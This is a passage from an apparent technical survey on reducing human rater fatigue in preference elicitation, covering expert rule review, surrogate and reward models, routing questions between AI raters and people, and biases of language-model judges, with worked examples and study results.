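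Each question became a greater burden on the simulated users, but their answers stayed as good as before. Burnat acknowledges that a tired person may answer less precisely, which would make each question less useful as well as more burdensome. His rule also simplifies by assuming that later choices add no more fatigue than earlier ones, and that a break does not reduce the burden.

It is also not known what α should be for real people. A team could try to estimate it from answer times, but the people in Ramírez and colleagues' experiment answered faster as the session went on, so a rule based on time alone would have suggested that they were becoming less tired. Asking people after every ten questions how much effort the last one took would be a better guide, although it adds another question each time.

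Until someone measures α, the practical lesson is to ask the demanding questions early and the simple ones later. This fits SNEAK's order of questions but conflicts with active querying, which tends to leave the closest pairs until last.

### Reviewing rules instead of judging examples

Sometimes a team can ask an expert about general rules instead of individual cases. Srinivasan and Menzies tried this when choosing settings for software and similar systems. A language model first proposed up to ten rules about how the settings affect the results. An expert marked each rule as valid, invalid or needing a change, or said that she was unsure. She then answered short follow-up questions by email, one at a time, such as why a promising combination of settings had done badly.

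Under one proposed rule, anyone who set a database to skip a step meant to protect data in a crash should keep a second safeguard on to reduce the risk. The expert rejected the rule because keeping the second safeguard for that purpose made no sense once the first was off. A program might have needed many comparisons between databases with different settings to learn the same thing from examples.

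Nine real experts completed the process for eight tasks. Each exchanged 6 to 10 emails over 5 to 17 days. Replies to the first email were up to 19 lines long, and later replies were one to three lines. The team then fixed the rules and used them to guide 20 searches per expert. Each search could test at most 24 combinations of settings.

The searches with expert rules were in the best statistical group on seven of the eight tasks, compared with six for a language model working without expert advice. But EZR, a simple program that uses neither an expert nor a language model, was also in the best group on seven. The searches with expert rules had better median results than EZR on every task where the two did not tie. The experts may therefore have helped a little, but a team should try something like EZR before asking for anyone's time.

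It is also unclear how much effort the experts saved. Srinivasan and Menzies recorded emails, lines and days, but not how long the experts worked, and an expert could write a two-line reply in a minute or after an hour's thought. They mention that knowledge engineers in the 1980s expected only 5 to 10 rules per expert per day, though those experts had to devise the rules themselves. Lustosa and Menzies note that people are better at criticising specific examples than at stating general principles, and a proposed rule at least gives them something specific to criticise.

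Reviewing rules can also lead to satisficing. The experts accepted 47 of the 61 proposed rules as they stood, changed eight, were unsure about five and rejected one. Most of the rules may have been sound, but a tired expert who clicked "valid" every time would have produced a similar record. Adding two or three rules known to be false would help distinguish these two cases.

The approach also applies more narrowly than the other methods. In these tasks, a computer could measure how well each combination of settings performed, and the experts only told it where to look. A person choosing a lamp has no such measurement. She might still confirm a rule such as "no visible screws" and skip several screens of lamps with screws, but would have to judge the remaining lamps by eye.

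## Surrogate models trained to answer for the person

A surrogate model is trained on a person's earlier answers and answers later queries in that person's place. If a designer is judging lamps, for example, the search can evaluate thousands of designs while she judges a few dozen. Whether this helps depends on how often the model answers as she would have, and on whether anyone notices when it doesn't.

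### The procedure

1. The person judges a varied set of designs while she is fresh.
2. The program fits a model that predicts her answers from measurable features of the designs, such as height or colour.
3. It tests the model on held-out answers, which she gave but which the program did not use for fitting.
4. If the predictions are good enough, the search runs on the model's answers.
5. The program returns to the person with some of the designs the model favours and a few that it doesn't, and she judges them.
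6. The program adds her new answers, refits the model and tests it again.

The third step is difficult with one person's data. If a model predicts 77 per cent of 20 held-out answers correctly, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. With 100 held-out answers it is still about 8 points, and few users will give 100 answers just to test a model. A common compromise is to split the answers into five parts, fit the model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing.

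A model's accuracy should also be compared with a simple baseline. *Feature selection in an interactive search-based PLA design approach* (2023) reports 99 per cent accuracy for a model that learns to rate software designs as a particular person would, even after dropping 30 per cent of the features. But if a person gives 95 per cent of designs the same rating, a program that always predicts that rating is 95 per cent accurate without having learned anything about the person.

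A team should also allow for the person's inconsistency. Suppose she gives the same answer 85 per cent of the time when a comparison is repeated. If her slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, a model that knew her preferences perfectly would agree with only about 92 per cent of her answers.

### Four lamps and three answers

Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, built a surrogate from choices between pairs. They called it a synthetic fitness because it replaces the fitness score that an ordinary evolutionary search would calculate. The University of Illinois' patent *Methods and systems for interactive computing* describes the method in detail.

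Suppose a user compares four lamps and gives three answers: A over B, C over D, and A over C. The program draws a graph with a point for each lamp and an arrow from each winner to the loser. For each lamp, it then counts how many others can be reached by following the arrows forwards, and how many by following them backwards. The user never compared A with D, but the arrows lead from A to C and from C to D, so the program counts D among the lamps that A beats.

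The patent derives a ranking from these two counts. The simplest way to combine them is to subtract losses from wins.

| Lamp | Height | Shade width | Wins | Losses | Difference | Score by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 cm | 30 cm | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 40 cm | 20 cm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 30 cm | 30 cm | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | 30 cm | 20 cm | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

Next, the program fits a regression, a formula that predicts the scores from the features. The patent uses support vector regression, which ignores errors below a chosen size. For these four lamps, a simple formula fits exactly:

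score = 0.2 × height + 0.1 × shade width − 7

The program can now search for lamps with a high score. If the workshop can make lamps up to 50 centimetres tall with shades up to 40 centimetres wide, the largest lamp has the highest score, 7. The program shows it to the user and adds arrows to the graph based on her verdict. In the patent's version, half the designs in each new round are ones she has already seen, and the other half come from the search on the model.

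The formula's ranking of C above B is a guess. The user never compared the two, and her answers fit the order A, B, C, D equally well. C ranked higher because she preferred it to D, while B was compared only with A, the winner. If she prefers B to C, shade width should count for twice as much as height, not half as much. Asking her to compare B with C would settle this, so it is a good next question.

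Ties cause another problem. If she says that B and C are equal, the program gives each lamp the other's wins and losses, so it records that B beats D. But the same answer also covers "don't know" and "don't care", so a tired user who chooses it to skip a hard pair would create preferences she never expressed.

### Order matters more than accuracy

According to the University of Illinois patent, a synthetic fitness should extrapolate, giving useful scores to designs unlike those the person has judged. It should also keep her order of preference, so that a design she preferred scores higher than the one she rejected. The scores themselves can be far off, since multiplying every lamp's score by ten would lead the search to the same lamp.

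Some obvious models lack both properties. The patent's example is a nearest-neighbour model, which scores a new design by averaging the scores of the most similar designs the person has judged. Suppose larger numbers are better and she has judged designs 40, 42 and 45, giving each a score equal to its number. If the model averages all three, it gives design 41 a score of 42.3 and ranks it above design 42. An average also can't exceed the highest score that went into it, so a search using this model would find no predicted improvement beyond design 45.

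According to the patent, the method needs only a seventh to a third as many evaluations. If an ordinary search needed 1,000 judgments, this method would need about 140 to 330, roughly in line with the 200 to 400 that Takagi's 10 to 20 screens of 20 pictures allow.

The evidence for that claim is thin. One person with no experience of interactive search used the program for ten runs at each of eight problem sizes. The inventors compared the results with a theoretical estimate for an ordinary search, not with results from a person using one. The hidden task also suited the method about as well as possible. It was a standard test problem in which a solution is a string of ones and zeros and more ones are always better. Each position contributes separately, so a linear formula can represent the preference exactly. Modelling a user who likes wide shades only on tall lamps would take a more complex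 formula, and probably more answers to fit it.

### Predicting choices or predicting scores

A surrogate can learn to answer the same question as the person, which of two designs is better, instead of ranking every design. Hornby and Bongard (2012), in *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, compared the two approaches using small neural networks.

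Their comparison model takes the features of two designs and predicts the winner. It learns from every preference that follows from the graph, so the three answers about lamps would give it four examples, including A over D, but none comparing B and C. Their score model sorts the designs into layers, with unbeaten designs at the top, and learns to predict the layer. It would put A in the first layer, B and C in the second and D in the third. The network would learn that B and C are equally good, although the user never said so.

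Between screens, the program evolves 75 drawings for 25 generations, using the model in place of the user, then shows the user 15 of the results. Hornby and Bongard tested it with a simulated user who wanted a square made of four connected lines. They ran each version 250 times. The table gives the share of runs that reached a certain quality and the average number of rounds of selection in those runs.

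| Quality reached | No surrogate | Score model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the best possible | 90% of runs, 32 rounds | 88%, 31 rounds | 97%, 16 rounds |
| 95% | 44%, 63 rounds | 70%, 43 rounds | 96%, 23 rounds |
| 99% | 3%, 69 rounds | 46%, 46 rounds | 84%, 25 rounds |

Hornby and Bongard summarise this as up to 2.7 times faster and 15 times more reliable. The benefit depends on how good the result has to be, and a user who wants only a rough result has little to gain. At 80 per cent of the best possible quality, the score model was no better than having no surrogate. On an easier task, drawing a triangle, the ordinary search reached that level in 6 rounds on average and the comparison model in about 4.

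A real user would probably gain less than the simulated one. The simulated user never tired or changed its target, and it judged drawings by the lengths of the lines, the angles between them and the gap where the shape should close. The program gave its models the line lengths and angles, which were most of what they needed. Someone choosing a lamp may care about something the program doesn't measure, such as whether it looks like one her grandmother owned, and a model couldn't learn that however many answers she gave.

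### Four rules against four learning methods

Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tested predictions on real users. Their program evolved designs for a microscopic vibrating weight held by thin, jointed legs, according to their calculated performance. It occasionally showed designs to an engineer, who could promote each one, demote it or leave its rank unchanged.

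In earlier tests, engineers had quickly demoted designs with certain faults, which the team turned into four rules. A design deserved demotion if its legs were too stiff, met at too sharp an angle, came too close together or were too stubby. The rules are fuzzy, so a fault can be present to a degree, and several mild faults can together lead to a demotion. Before the engineer looked at a screen, the program filled in the ratings the rules predicted, and she changed those she disagreed with.

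Six people completed nine runs and rated about 140 designs in each. On average, the prediction matched the final rating 77 per cent of the time. Always predicting "leave alone" would have matched about 56 per cent of the time. The number of ratings that users had to change fell from an average of 62 per run to 32, and Kamalian and colleagues estimated that the predictions reduced effort by 51 per cent on average. For users with experience of designing such devices, 85 per cent of predictions matched and effort fell by 60 per cent, compared with 60 and 35 per cent for the others.

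The team also tried four standard learning methods: nearest neighbours, decision trees, combinations of many small decision trees, and support vector machines. They trained these on the 927 designs they had used to tune the rules, all rated by one team member. The combined trees did best on the users' ratings, but matched only 68 per cent of them and would have saved about 30 per cent of the effort.

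The comparison favoured the hand-written rules over the learned models in two ways, so it doesn't show that such rules predict people better. First, the rules used four features that the team had picked out by watching engineers, while the learning methods had to work from the raw length, width and angle of every part. Second, the learning methods had to predict ratings that the rules may have influenced. Users gave these ratings with the rules' predictions already on the screen, and Kamalian and colleagues suspect that some left a prediction alone unless they strongly disagreed. A model usually does worse on new people, but the rules matched 77 per cent of these ratings and only 73 per cent of the ratings that the team had used to tune them.

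The 51 per cent saving that Kamalian and colleagues reported was also only in clicks. The engineer still had to look at every design to decide whether the prediction was right. This may be quick for a drawing of a few beams, but a rater who found a grade already filled in for two long chatbot replies would save one click and still have a thousand words to read. She would also have a new way to satisfice, by accepting the suggested grade.

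To reduce the number of designs a user has to view as well as rate, a program must hide some of them. *Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists* (2005) proposes doing this for computer-generated art, using filters that remove unsuitable images and "artificial art critics" that supply some of the scores. Hiding images is riskier than filling in their ratings, because the user can correct a wrong rating but not the removal of an image she never saw.

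### When the model should take over

In these systems, the person keeps judging throughout, but others hand over to the model completely. *Machine Learning for User Modeling in an Interactive Genetic Algorithm* (Araújo and Paixão, 2014) describes a search that helps a software engineer choose which features to include in a product's next version. The search evolves 500 candidate plans for 100 generations, so an engineer who judged all of them would face 50,000 questions. Araújo and Paixão suggested handing over after a set number of answers or at a required level of confidence in the model.

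Araújo, Paixao and colleagues (2016), in *An Architecture based on interactive optimization and machine learning*, adopted a set number of human grades. Before the search starts, the engineer decides how many plans she is willing to grade and how much weight her grades should have compared with a calculated score that reflects how important each feature is to the product's customers. She grades the first plans the search produces, up to her chosen number, and the program then trains a model that grades the rest. If a search needed 50,000 grades and she chose to give 50, the model would give the other 49,950. The software practitioners who tried the system all rated the experience 4 out of 5 for effectiveness, which shows that they liked it but not that the model graded as they would have.

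With a fixed number of grades, the engineer knows in advance how much work she has agreed to, but the number doesn't take into account whether the model has learned anything. Fifty grades may be plenty for someone who just dislikes expensive plans and far too few for someone with complicated reasons.

The program could instead hand over to the model when the user shows signs of fatigue, such as slower or more erratic answers. This protects her, but again the model may not be ready. Speed is also an unreliable sign, because practice changes it too.

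A program that waits until the model is accurate enough before handing over to it can wait too long, because it measures accuracy against the user's latest answers, which get worse as she tires. Suppose the model picks the option she really prefers in 85 per cent of pairs, and she does so in 90 per cent while fresh. If their errors are unrelated, the two will agree on 78 per cent of pairs. When fatigue lowers her figure to 70 per cent, they will agree on only 64 per cent. A program that requires 75 per cent agreement would therefore hand over if it tested the model while she was fresh, but would keep asking her questions if it tested the same model once she was tired.

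Guo, Gong and Wang (2007), in *Adaptive Evaluation Strategy Based on Surrogate Model*, describe a clothing design system that gradually hands evaluation from the user to a surrogate model. At first, the user judges every design. The model then judges a share of the designs that depends on both its precision and the user's fatigue. In the last phase, the model judges every design, and the program enlarges the population because nobody has to look at it. Guo and colleagues report less fatigue and a faster search than with a fixed share.

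A planner could combine the two signals more cautiously. The program would test the model only on answers from early in the session and let it take over the search only if it passed. If the user tired before then, the session would end and resume another day. This would take longer, but it would avoid handing the search to a poor model just because the user was tired.

### A break-even point

Suppose a person chooses the option she really prefers 90 per cent of the time for her first 50 questions. After that, her accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points with each question. A surrogate is right 77 per cent of the time. The two are equal when:

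90 − 0.1 × (question number − 50) = 77

By this calculation, the surrogate answers better than she does from question 180 onward. The 77 per cent comes from Kamalian and colleagues, although their figure is for matching one of three ratings, not for choosing between two options. The other numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Accuracy of the surrogate | Loss of 0.05 points per question | Loss of 0.1 points | Loss of 0.2 points |
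|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Question 450 | Question 250 | Question 150 |
| 77% | Question 310 | Question 180 | Question 115 |
| 85% | Question 150 | Question 100 | Question 75 |

If she didn't tire, as in many of the choice experiments, the surrogate would never overtake her. A team that uses this calculation therefore has to measure her decline first, for example by repeating some early questions later.

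The comparison should use her current accuracy, because a manager who watched her average over the whole session would hand over far too late. In the example, that average stays above 77 per cent until about question 350, when her current accuracy has already fallen to about 60 per cent.

The surrogate may also be more accurate than its rate of agreement with her, because some of the disagreements are her own mistakes. If it agrees with 77 per cent of her fresh answers, she is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, then the surrogate is right about 84 per cent of the time and the break-even point comes earlier, at about question 113. But if the surrogate has learned her mistakes, their errors are related and this correction overstates the surrogate's accuracy.

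Her answers can be more useful than the surrogate's even when both are equally accurate. When she judges an unfamiliar lamp at question 200, she may be careless, but her answer can still reveal something new about her taste. The surrogate's answers are inferred only from her earlier ones. They can steer a search, but adding them to the training data as if they were hers would make the model more confident without adding any information about her.

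Another alternative to the surrogate is the same person after a rest. If she is back at 90 per cent the next morning, she will start out more accurate than the surrogate that beat her at question 181. A project that can wait would do better to search with the surrogate that evening and ask her again the next day.

### The reward model as a surrogate

A reward model in RLHF does the same job on a much larger scale, scoring new replies so that training can continue without a person reading each one.

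Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the approach to modern machine learning. They trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one showing better behaviour. A reward model learned from these choices, and the program learned to score highly on it. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

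Their method follows the same six steps. The program collected more comparisons during training and kept refitting the reward model. It fitted several reward models and chose pairs of clips for which their predictions differed. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random. This is the inattention rate ε, which they kept fixed rather than letting it rise during the session.

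To fit a reward model, developers usually adjust it until it gives the choices people made a high probability under the Bradley–Terry formula. For each comparison, it pays a penalty of:

−ln σ(score of the chosen reply − score of the rejected reply)

The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so it pushes the model towards ranking replies in the order people prefer, which is the second of the two properties that the University of Illinois patent requires. It can't guarantee that order, because people contradict one another and no set of scores fits contradictory answers.

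A reward model extrapolates more easily than a formula about lamps. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so they don't have to choose features by hand. Because the model can already process the replies, the comparisons only have to train it to predict which ones people prefer.

Reward models also differ from personal surrogates such as the lamp model in that they stand in for thousands of raters rather than one user. If 60 per cent of the raters prefer short replies and 40 per cent prefer long ones, the reward model learns a mild preference for short replies that may not match any rater's own. The lamp model's user can look at the result and object, but no single rater is in a position to notice that the reward model's predictions no longer match her answers.

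### Copying tired answers

A surrogate can answer for a person without tiring, but it can also learn habits the person formed while tired. If they started always picking the longer reply late in the session, the model applies that preference to every reply it judges afterwards.

Held-out answers from the same session won't reveal the habit, because it affects some of them too. A simple check is to fit one model to the first half of the session and another to the second half, then compare how they rank the same designs. If the rankings differ more than those from models fitted to random halves of the person's answers, something changed during the session, but the check can't distinguish tiredness from learning or a new preference.

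### A person who changes her mind

If she really has changed her mind, the model should be updated to fit her new taste. A surrogate that weights all her answers equally will settle between her old and new tastes, and may produce a lamp she never wanted.

The University of Illinois patent addresses part of this. When a user's answers form a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the program normally breaks it by deleting the oldest answer. This is right if the user has since discovered what she wants, but if she is worn out, it discards the judgment she made when fresh. The patent also mentions asking her which answer she stands by, which adds a question but separates the two cases.

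Once the model answers everything, the search continues towards what the user liked at the handover, even if her tastes change. Even before then, a surrogate can narrow what she sees. If it has learned that she likes sober cars, it will stop showing her strange headlights, and she won't have the chance to find out that she likes them. Including on each screen a few designs that the model doesn't favour gives her that chance, though she will waste some time looking at designs she doesn't like.

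### Errors far from the answers

A surrogate is most reliable for designs like those the person judged. The lamp formula fits all four lamps perfectly, but its highest-scoring lamp is 50 centimetres tall, ten centimetres taller than any of them. The user might well think that 42 centimetres is ideal and 50 is ridiculous, and no test on lamps of 30 and 40 centimetres could have revealed this.

Handing over to the model after a fixed number of answers can make the problem worse. In Araújo and colleagues' design, the engineer grades the first plans in the search. With 500 plans in each generation and a limit of 50 grades, she would see only plans from the first generation, which are usually random. The model would have to choose between the much better plans of the hundredth generation without having learned how she tells good plans apart. Spreading the same 50 grades over the whole search would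 help. The calculated score in this system also limits the effect of the model's errors, because it stays correct throughout the search.

When Christiano and colleagues ran offline tests using only comparisons from the beginning of training, a program playing the tennis-like game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and its rallies went on without end. Meta helped prevent this kind of failure in Llama 2 by collecting human choices in weekly batches, with raters comparing replies from recent versions of the chatbot.

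### Searching for the model's mistakes

An optimiser searches for designs that the surrogate model scores highly, which include both good designs and designs the model overrates. The more designs it examines, the more likely it is to find one that the model scores far too highly.

Suppose 1,000 lamps differ in how much the user would like them, with a standard deviation of one point, and the surrogate's errors are random and just as large. The highest predicted score will be about 4.6 points above average, but that lamp's true score will be only about half as far above average, at 2.3 points. The best lamp in the set would score about 3.2 points above average. The surrogate still finds a very good lamp without the user having to look through the thousand.

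Errors that all point the same way are more harmful. If her ideal lamp is 42 centimetres tall but the formula adds 0.2 to the score for every extra centimetre, searching harder improves the lamps only until they reach 42 centimetres, and then makes them worse. Enlarging the population in the final phase, as Guo and colleagues do, helps if the model predicts her taste accurately. If it doesn't, the program finds the wrong lamp sooner, at a stage when she no longer judges any of them.

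To limit this, the program can stay close to designs she has judged, much as RLHF developers penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. It can also fit several models and treat their predictions as unreliable where they disagree, though models trained on the same four lamps may all make the same mistake. The most direct protection is to show her the winning design before searching further, since she would need only a few seconds to reject a lamp that was far too tall.

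## Using AI raters for some of the questions

An AI rater is a general language model that answers queries from written instructions. It doesn't need training on a particular person's answers, so unlike a surrogate such as the lamp formula, it can start before she has answered any questions. But it also starts with no information about her. The planner's main decision is therefore which questions to give the model and which to keep for people.

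### How a language model answers a preference query

A program sends the model a prompt that contains the two options and explains how to judge them. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use a prompt that describes the task, lists the client's principles for judging and gives a few examples. One principle might be to prefer a reply that admits uncertainty over one that guesses. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) adds intermediate steps. The model first assesses two stretches of traffic control separately on each goal, then assesses how well each stretch balances the goals. It then answers 1 or 2 for the better stretch, or 0 if it isn't confident. The program drops the pairs marked 0.

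Some models favour whichever option comes first, so it helps to ask each question twice, swapping the order the second time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program can often read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. The average, 0.70, is a fairer estimate than either. If the second figure were 0.40, the model would be picking the first option both times, and the program could average the two answers, drop the pair or refer it to a person.

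Another way to get a probability is to run the model repeatedly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran their model 50 times per question and defined its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common answer. If all 50 runs are valid and 31 give that answer, the confidence is 0.62.

### From replacing raters to sharing the work

Early work aimed to replace human raters. In 2022, Bai and colleagues published Constitutional AI, in which a language model judged replies for harmlessness against a written list of principles. In 2023, Lee and colleagues proposed scaling up RLHF by using AI feedback in place of human feedback.

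More recent projects combine human and AI raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a first stage that gathered about a million preference pairs. People labelled a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set using the human preferences as a guide. The team then looked for gold pairs that its reward model got wrong and drew similar new pairs for the next round.

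In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2025) study how to divide comparisons between people and a language model. Their program predicts which comparisons would gain from a human answer, sends those to people and gives the rest to the language model. They then train the chatbot on both sets of labels. The prediction is difficult because the program has to guess where the language model is wrong before anyone has checked.

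### Finding the pairs the model got wrong

Xu and colleagues make that guess with a reward model:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these labels. For each pair, the program subtracts the score of the reply GPT-4o rejected from the score of the reply it chose, and ranks the pairs by the result.
3. The program keeps GPT-4o's labels at the top of the ranking, where the reward model strongly agrees with them. At the very bottom, where it strongly disagrees, the program reverses the labels without asking anyone.
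4. People label pairs from the low end of the ranking, starting next to the reversed ones.
5. A new reward model learns from the top pairs and the human answers. The program repeats each human answer several times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't drown it out. Then the cycle starts again.

A reward model learns the patterns that hold across most pairs, so its prediction can differ from a label it was trained on when that label contradicts those patterns.

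Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public set of judgments of chatbot replies, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries. GPT-4o alone agreed with 74.7 per cent of the human labels on HH-RLHF and 78.8 per cent on TL;DR. With human answers on 6 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7 per cent of the TL;DR pairs, agreement rose to 89.6 and 88.0 per cent respectively. On HH-RLHF, each human answer on a selected pair raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as an answer on a randomly chosen pair.

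They also trained chatbots on the labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each chatbot better than the model it started from.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The mixed labels did better than the all-human ones, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their method filtering out noisy human answers. But they took the human answers from existing datasets instead of asking people to label only the selected pairs in a session, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people answer when the easy pairs are removed.

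The method can also miss biases that GPT-4o applies consistently. If GPT-4o consistently favoured long replies, the reward model would learn that preference too and put the affected pairs near the top, where people would see very few of them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top, but it is less than 0.1 per cent of the data and is meant to catch gross misunderstandings.

### Sending low-confidence questions to people

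Jain and colleagues collected new human answers. The task was to check, using web searches, whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater and 475 people recruited online judged 1,918 sentences, with about five or six people judging each one. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the people's majority vote replaced the AI rating wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which was the case for 280 sentences, or 15 per cent.

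| Share correct | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | 92% | 87.7% |
| People, by majority vote | 71.3% | 82% | 80.6% |
| Routed | 71.3% | 92% | 89.3% |

The middle column follows from the other two. People did worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low, so combining the two worked better than using either alone.

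People also found the 280 sentences harder, getting 71 per cent of them right against 82 per cent of the rest. The raters saw these sentences mixed in with easier ones. If a session of only hard sentences lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, they would do no better than the AI, and the routing would gain nothing.

An AI rater's confidence also predicts its mistakes imperfectly. The AI rater made about 111 mistakes on the 280 sentences that went to people and about 125 on the 1,638 that didn't, so more than half of its mistakes would go unchecked.

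### People the model predicts badly

Unlike the accuracy of a sentence, the best choice of lamp depends on who is choosing. An AI rater with only general instructions will tend to answer for a typical person, and a description of the individual may not help much. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person would, given text that the person had written. In many set-ups, the answers stayed close to the population average. Such answers can look accurate because most people are near the average, but they miss what is distinctive about the person.

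Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, therefore route questions according to whose preferences the model gets wrong. They estimate the model's error on each comparison by asking other models:

expected error = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Here p is the model's estimate of the probability that the person would choose the first option, and q is the average estimate from three other models. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the expected error is 0.41. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.09. The method therefore prioritises confident answers that other models dispute, which routing based on the model's own confidence would not select.

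The method can also give extra weight to people whom the AI labels represent badly. In one setting that Ding and colleagues tested, a question to someone whose AI labels score 0.6 out of 1 for accuracy counts about four times as much as an equally useful question to someone whose labels score 0.9. With that setting and double weight for a chosen group, collecting true answers on 20 per cent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between training on AI labels alone and on true labels alone.

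Those training experiments used synthetic characters whose preferences were already on file, so none of them could tire. Real people might, because the method concentrates its questions on some people. Suppose 100 people have 100 comparisons each, and the budget covers 20 per cent, or 2,000 answers. If half of these go to the ten people whom the model predicts worst, each of the ten must answer all 100 of her comparisons, while everyone else answers about 11. A rule that tracks each person's workload could prevent this, but with some loss of accuracy.

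### Language models as simulated decision-makers

In interactive optimisation, a language model can replace the user throughout the search. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) presents this as a way to automate interactive evolutionary computation, with language models scoring qualities that people can describe but not calculate.

*An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) compares such a search with real people. The program evolves virtual soft robots made of small blocks. A model that can process images receives snapshots of two robots in motion and chooses the more "adorable", "weird" or "solemn" movement. The program then swaps their order and accepts the choice only if the model picks the same robot again.

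Nine students did the same task, three for each word. In the first generation, where the students and the model judged the same pairs, they agreed on 43 per cent of choices for "adorably", 62 per cent for "weirdly" and 56 per cent for "solemnly". Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. With 90 choices per word, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so only the figure for "weirdly" is clearly better than chance.

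Even so, the final robots were broadly similar. Under "weirdly", both searches produced bodies that spread wide open, and under "solemnly", both produced nearly square ones, although the model's were often hollow and the students' dense. Perhaps a search with a broad goal can reach similar designs even when the individual choices differ. Miyazaki and colleagues used a small model that runs on one graphics card, and a larger one might agree with people more often. They also couldn't tell how often two students, or the same student asked twice, would have agreed, so 62 per cent agreement may be closer to the highest achievable rate than it looks.

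Using AI raters could spare the students a tiring task. Each student made 30 choices in each of 20 generations, 600 in all, and typed the feature that decided each choice. Afterwards, they tended to report more fatigue and less concentration, though most found the task interesting.

Other researchers use simulated people to test optimisation software. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) had language models play school principals, parents and officials who wanted new start times for ten schools. Each simulated person rated schedules by a hidden formula but discussed them in ordinary language. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, software that could ask follow-up questions found the person's best schedule 65 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent after a single exchange. *LILO* (2025) also uses a language model, given a written description of someone's preferences,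 to supply feedback for Bayesian optimisation. Such tests measure how well software draws out a preference that a researcher wrote down in advance. A real principal may not have a settled preference, and may stop answering sooner.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that a simulation can lead to the wrong conclusion. They tested programs that learn a person's writing style from her edits to a series of summaries. When GPT-4o played the user, both learning methods needed only one edit to beat a program that learned nothing. With 30 real people, one method showed no significant improvement over the session. The other improved, but everyone in that group seemed to have only cut sentences, and Gröner and Chiou saw signs of fatigue in the group's work. They concluded that neither method had been worth using.

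GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its style easier to learn. It also never satisficed. Of the 64 people who finished the study, Gröner and Chiou excluded 34 because they had worked implausibly fast or left the first summary unchanged. That left 8 to 13 people per method, so the comparison between methods is weak. But a real product would have users like the 34, and tests with only simulated users would leave them out.

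### Biases that don't wear off

An AI rater's main advantage over a person is that it judges its ten-thousandth pair the same way it judged its first, but any bias it has is just as stable.

Position bias used to be the best-known problem, but it seems to be fading. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in the five 2026 language models it tested as judges, although all five still had a length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports length effects about a tenth the size of those in studies from around 2023, but it used only one set of judging instructions. The two findings are compatible because a small bias can still be detectable.

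The direction of the length bias also varies between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models preferred replies padded with extra text, Claude preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A team should therefore test the model it plans to use. It could take 50 pairs of replies on which people agree, pad the worse reply in each with filler, and count how many of the model's verdicts change.

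Asking in both orders doesn't correct a bias towards longer replies, and *Judging the Judges* reports that it lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on items designed to mislead a judge. Adding a second model may not help much either, because models can share errors, and shared errors don't cancel out, just as they don't among raters who all pick the longer reply. When *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* changed the emotional tone of replies, some rewrites reversed the verdict of almost every judge, while others reversed almost none.

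### When people review the model's answers

A team can also let the model answer all the questions and ask people to correct its mistakes. This may be less tiring, and it keeps a person involved in every decision. But people may simply accept the model's answers, as some of Kamalian and colleagues' engineers seem to have done with ratings the program had filled in.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and mark which themes from a list applied. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

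| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

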